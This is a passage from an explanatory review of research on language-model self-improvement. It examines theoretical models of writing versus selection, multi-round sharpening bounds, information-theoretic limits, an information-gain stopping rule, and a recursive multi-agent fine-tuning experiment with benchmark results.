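The constants depend on the model and the task, and α is larger than β, so ordinary responses improve faster than selected ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that G shrinks at a rate proportional to its distance from b/k. It therefore approaches that value exponentially, and U_s levels off at

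final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (initial G − b/k)

Suppose U_s starts at 100 and U_v at 60, b is zero, and α is three times β. The initial gap is 40, so U_s falls by 1.5 × 40 = 60 and both quantities end at 40. The language model's ordinary responses end up better than its selected responses were at the start, because the selected ones improved too. If β were zero, U_s would stop at 60, so the ceiling in this theoretical model depends on how much selection improves along with writing.

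The equations also imply, implausibly, that a worse writer can finish ahead of a better one. If U_s starts at 120 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, it ends at 30 instead of 40. Sun and colleagues present a larger initial gap as a source of greater improvement, but it's hard to believe that α and β would stay the same for a weaker writer. They chose the equations to describe the observed behavior and did not derive them from how networks learn.

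Exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in Phi-4-mini's uncertainty on two mathematics datasets over ten passes through the training data. However, a curve with an adjustable height, speed and limit will fit most quantities that fall quickly and then settle, so the fit is better evidence for the shape of the decline than for the explanation of it. The curves also predict a plateau, so they can't represent the collapses that Shafayat and colleagues and Rentschler and Roberts observed in longer runs. Uncertainty can stay low during a collapse, because a model that gives the same stock answer to everything has very low uncertainty.

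Among three versions of a small Llama-type model, the fitted α was 146 for the least-trained version and 16 for one already trained with reinforcement learning. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that reasoning models gain little from judging themselves.

### Adding a little outside data

Sun and colleagues then replaced some of the model's chosen responses with responses from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. They treat this as an improvement in U_v and use their equations to predict that only the total amount added matters, not when it is added. The table shows accuracy on the training problems after self-improvement alone and with the outside responses added at different times.

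| Model and problems | None | All in the first pass | Spread evenly | All in the eighth pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 45.1% | 46.3% | 46.6% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 49.2% | 53.5% | 52.7% | 51.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.2% |

The timing of the outside data made little difference in three of the four cases. The exception was Llama on MATH, where adding it early beat adding it late by 2.2 points. That is large compared with the average benefit of 3.4 points, so the prediction holds only roughly. The outside data extended the improvement only on MATH, where its source, DeepSeek-V3, was much more accurate than either small model, solving 60% of the problems. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-V3's 91% was barely above what the small models reached by themselves, and its responses did not help.

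### Recovering from a poor start

If a model rarely writes its highest-rated output, one round of training will probably miss it. Several rounds might find it, because each starts from the model that the previous round sharpened. Fu and colleagues analyze this case in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*. They also use log probability as the reward, but take it from the current model in each round. They measure the quality of a starting point by a condition number, κ, which is Huang and colleagues' coverage coefficient recalculated for the current model. κ is near 1 when the model nearly always gives the same response to a prompt, and large when it spreads its probability widely.

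Their first result concerns a single round with n training examples. There are hard cases in which any method will leave the model unsure of its best response on a share of prompts of at least about

√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate models) / n)

where κ₀ is the starting condition number. A model that spreads its probability almost evenly over 10,000 responses has a κ₀ of about 10,000, so a few thousand examples can't reliably sharpen it in one round.

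For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the same kind of failure. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is proportional to

(1/√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T − 1)/2)]

Here c is the lowest probability the model gives to its favorite response, on any prompt and in any round. The second term in the brackets reflects the influence of the starting point, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. With n at 10,000, c at 0.01 and κ₀ at 100, it is 10 after one round, 3.0 after two and 0.9 after three. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds let a model overcome a poor start.

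The formula supports a weaker claim, that extra rounds can at most halve the limit, from 20 towards 10 in this example. Because c covers every round, including the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c, so the fading term is never larger than the constant term, which is 10 here. A poor start also means a small c, and c stays in the formula however long training continues. Repetition may well help a weak model by more than this, but the proof doesn't establish it.

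The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the favorite response is good. If a model gave the wrong total for the three children's pictures with 99% probability, its condition number on that problem would be 1.01, and by this measure training would have succeeded. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are meant to make the model internally consistent, not to fit an outside preference. They expect better performance to follow and describe the process as a safeguard against collapse. But a model that has collapsed onto one answer also fully meets the theory's standard for confidence and consistency.

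### Can a closed loop add information?

A more general objection to self-improvement comes from information theory. Wang and colleagues consider a loop in which a model generates its own training data and learns from it, with no signal about the target ability except what its weights already contain. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that processing something can't increase the information it carries about anything else. Generating data and training on it are both forms of processing, so

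information about the target in the next model ≤ information about the target in the current model

This holds for any method of generation or training that meets the assumption. Suppose a clinical trial finishes after a model's training data ends, and nothing in that data determines the result. Even if the model writes a thousand reports of the trial, judges them and trains on the best, it will gain no information about the result.

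Huang and colleagues answer that self-improvement is a matter of computation. A model may contain "hidden knowledge" that it can't easily use, and training can make that knowledge accessible. For example, the number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, so in the sense of information theory, anyone who knows the number already has full information about them, but they still have to do some work to find 89 and 97. The inequality covers only information, not the work needed to use it, so it doesn't limit how much more accurate a model can become at questions whose answers its knowledge already determines.

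Both arguments are correct, but they apply to different kinds of improvement. The rules of Sudoku determine a puzzle's solution, which is why Song and colleagues' largest model could nearly triple its accuracy by checking its own grids. A model can also correct some factual errors by computation. For example, if it gives a wrong dose but can recall the recommended amount per kilogram and the patient's weight, it could find the mistake by multiplying them.

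Training on its own judgments can make a story-writing model more consistent in applying standards it has already learned, such as keeping the plot coherent or cutting repeated images. It can't teach the model that readers have recently grown tired of a certain kind of ending, because the model's judgments about readers come from text people wrote before it was trained.

The inequality strictly applies to few of the methods researchers use, because most let in outside information through rubrics, human prompts or checks on when to stop. It also does not predict how soon improvement will end, since it would hold whether a model stopped improving after one round or after a thousand.

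### Detecting when a round adds nothing new

To find the stopping point in practice, Wang and colleagues measure how much each round's text differs from the last. They train a small separate model, with 160 million weights, on the questions and answers from the previous round. They then compare how well it predicts the two rounds:

learnable information gain = average prediction error on the new round's text − average prediction error on the previous round's text

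The prediction error is the negative log probability per token. If the small model predicts the new text as easily as the old, the latest round adds little that is new.

In one study of six self-improvement methods, each run for 15 rounds, accuracy rose, leveled off and then fell with every method. The information gain dropped below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once the gain had stayed below that threshold for two rounds in a row gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% without the rule, and came within a point of the best version saved in each run. The rule can be applied without an answer key, which makes it attractive for open-ended work.

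But the measure detects novelty rather than quality. If a fiction model developed a strange new style that its judge overrated, the text would be hard to predict, so the information gain would rise even as the stories got worse. Wang and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics and some programming, where they could use correct answers to confirm that it stopped training at a good time.

They also continued training after the stopping point with questions from outside collections, which the model still answered itself. Its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.6 to 55.7, so new questions alone can produce some further improvement. The most helpful questions were similar to those the model had been getting wrong and different from what it had recently practiced.

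### Does an improved model judge better?

In Sun and colleagues' equations, the ceiling rises if selection improves along with writing. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, provide a test of this with Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than most in this field of research. The tasks were small research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report on it. One cycle worked like this:

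1. The model carries out a project by following a written workflow, which divides the work among several copies of the model and specifies what each one reports back.
2. The same model compares the result with the best one so far, and then rewrites the workflow in light of its comparison. This repeats several times.
3. The model carries out each project 18 times with the best workflow and ranks the results by comparing pairs.
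4. Fine-tuning trains the model on the records of the top 15 runs, with the workflow removed from the prompt.

The improved model then takes over doing the work, judging it and revising the workflows. Lee and colleagues trained it only on records of doing the work, yet its agreement with the judgments of two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rose from 73% before training to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. This is good evidence that a model's judgment need not deteriorate when it trains on its own choices. It is weaker evidence that the model became a better judge of quality, since the stronger models may share its biases, and agreement also depends on how different the compared results are.

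The stronger models also compared the trained model's work with the original's on three projects not used in training. They preferred the trained model's work 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Three projects is a very small test. After the first cycle, the trained model did better on only one project, where it won 68.3% of the verdicts, and slightly worse on the other two.

Results on public benchmarks suggest the model mainly learned to finish its work. In MLR-Bench, a model has to carry out a machine learning project and write a paper, and a missing paper scores zero.

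| Measure | Original | One cycle | Two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench score, out of 10 | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Papers delivered, out of 60 | 31 | 36 | 50 |
| Average score of delivered papers | 3.07 | 3.00 | 2.88 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks passed | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks passed | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

The finished papers did not improve on average, although Lee and colleagues caution that the three models finished different sets of papers, and the additional papers may have been on harder topics. On AstaBench, a second research benchmark, the number of finished reports also rose, but their average score did not. Accuracy fell slightly on the two programming benchmarks, where tests determine whether an answer is correct.

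Finishing more often is still useful, and it is the kind of improvement that sharpening predicts. The original model could already divide work among copies of itself when told to, but it did so in only 1 of 110 runs when given only the task. After two cycles, it did so in 87 of 110. When Lee and colleagues told both the original and the once-trained model to organize a team, the trained model's share of favorable verdicts fell from 62.4% to 53.5%. Much of the first cycle's benefit therefore came from training the model to do by default what the right prompt could already get it to do.

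After one round of fine-tuning, the model won only 17.3% of comparisons with the best runs its predecessor had produced with a workflow, so it had learned only part of what it could from the selected runs.

Two cycles are enough to tell whether a second can add to the first, but not whether the gains are speeding up or running out. Agreement with the outside judges rose by 18 points in the first cycle and 2 in the second, while the win rate over the original grew more in the second. The experiment also ended before the point where other loops have failed. In Wang and colleagues' 15-round run, accuracy was still rising after two rounds, peaked at the fourth, and was below its second-round level by the eighth.
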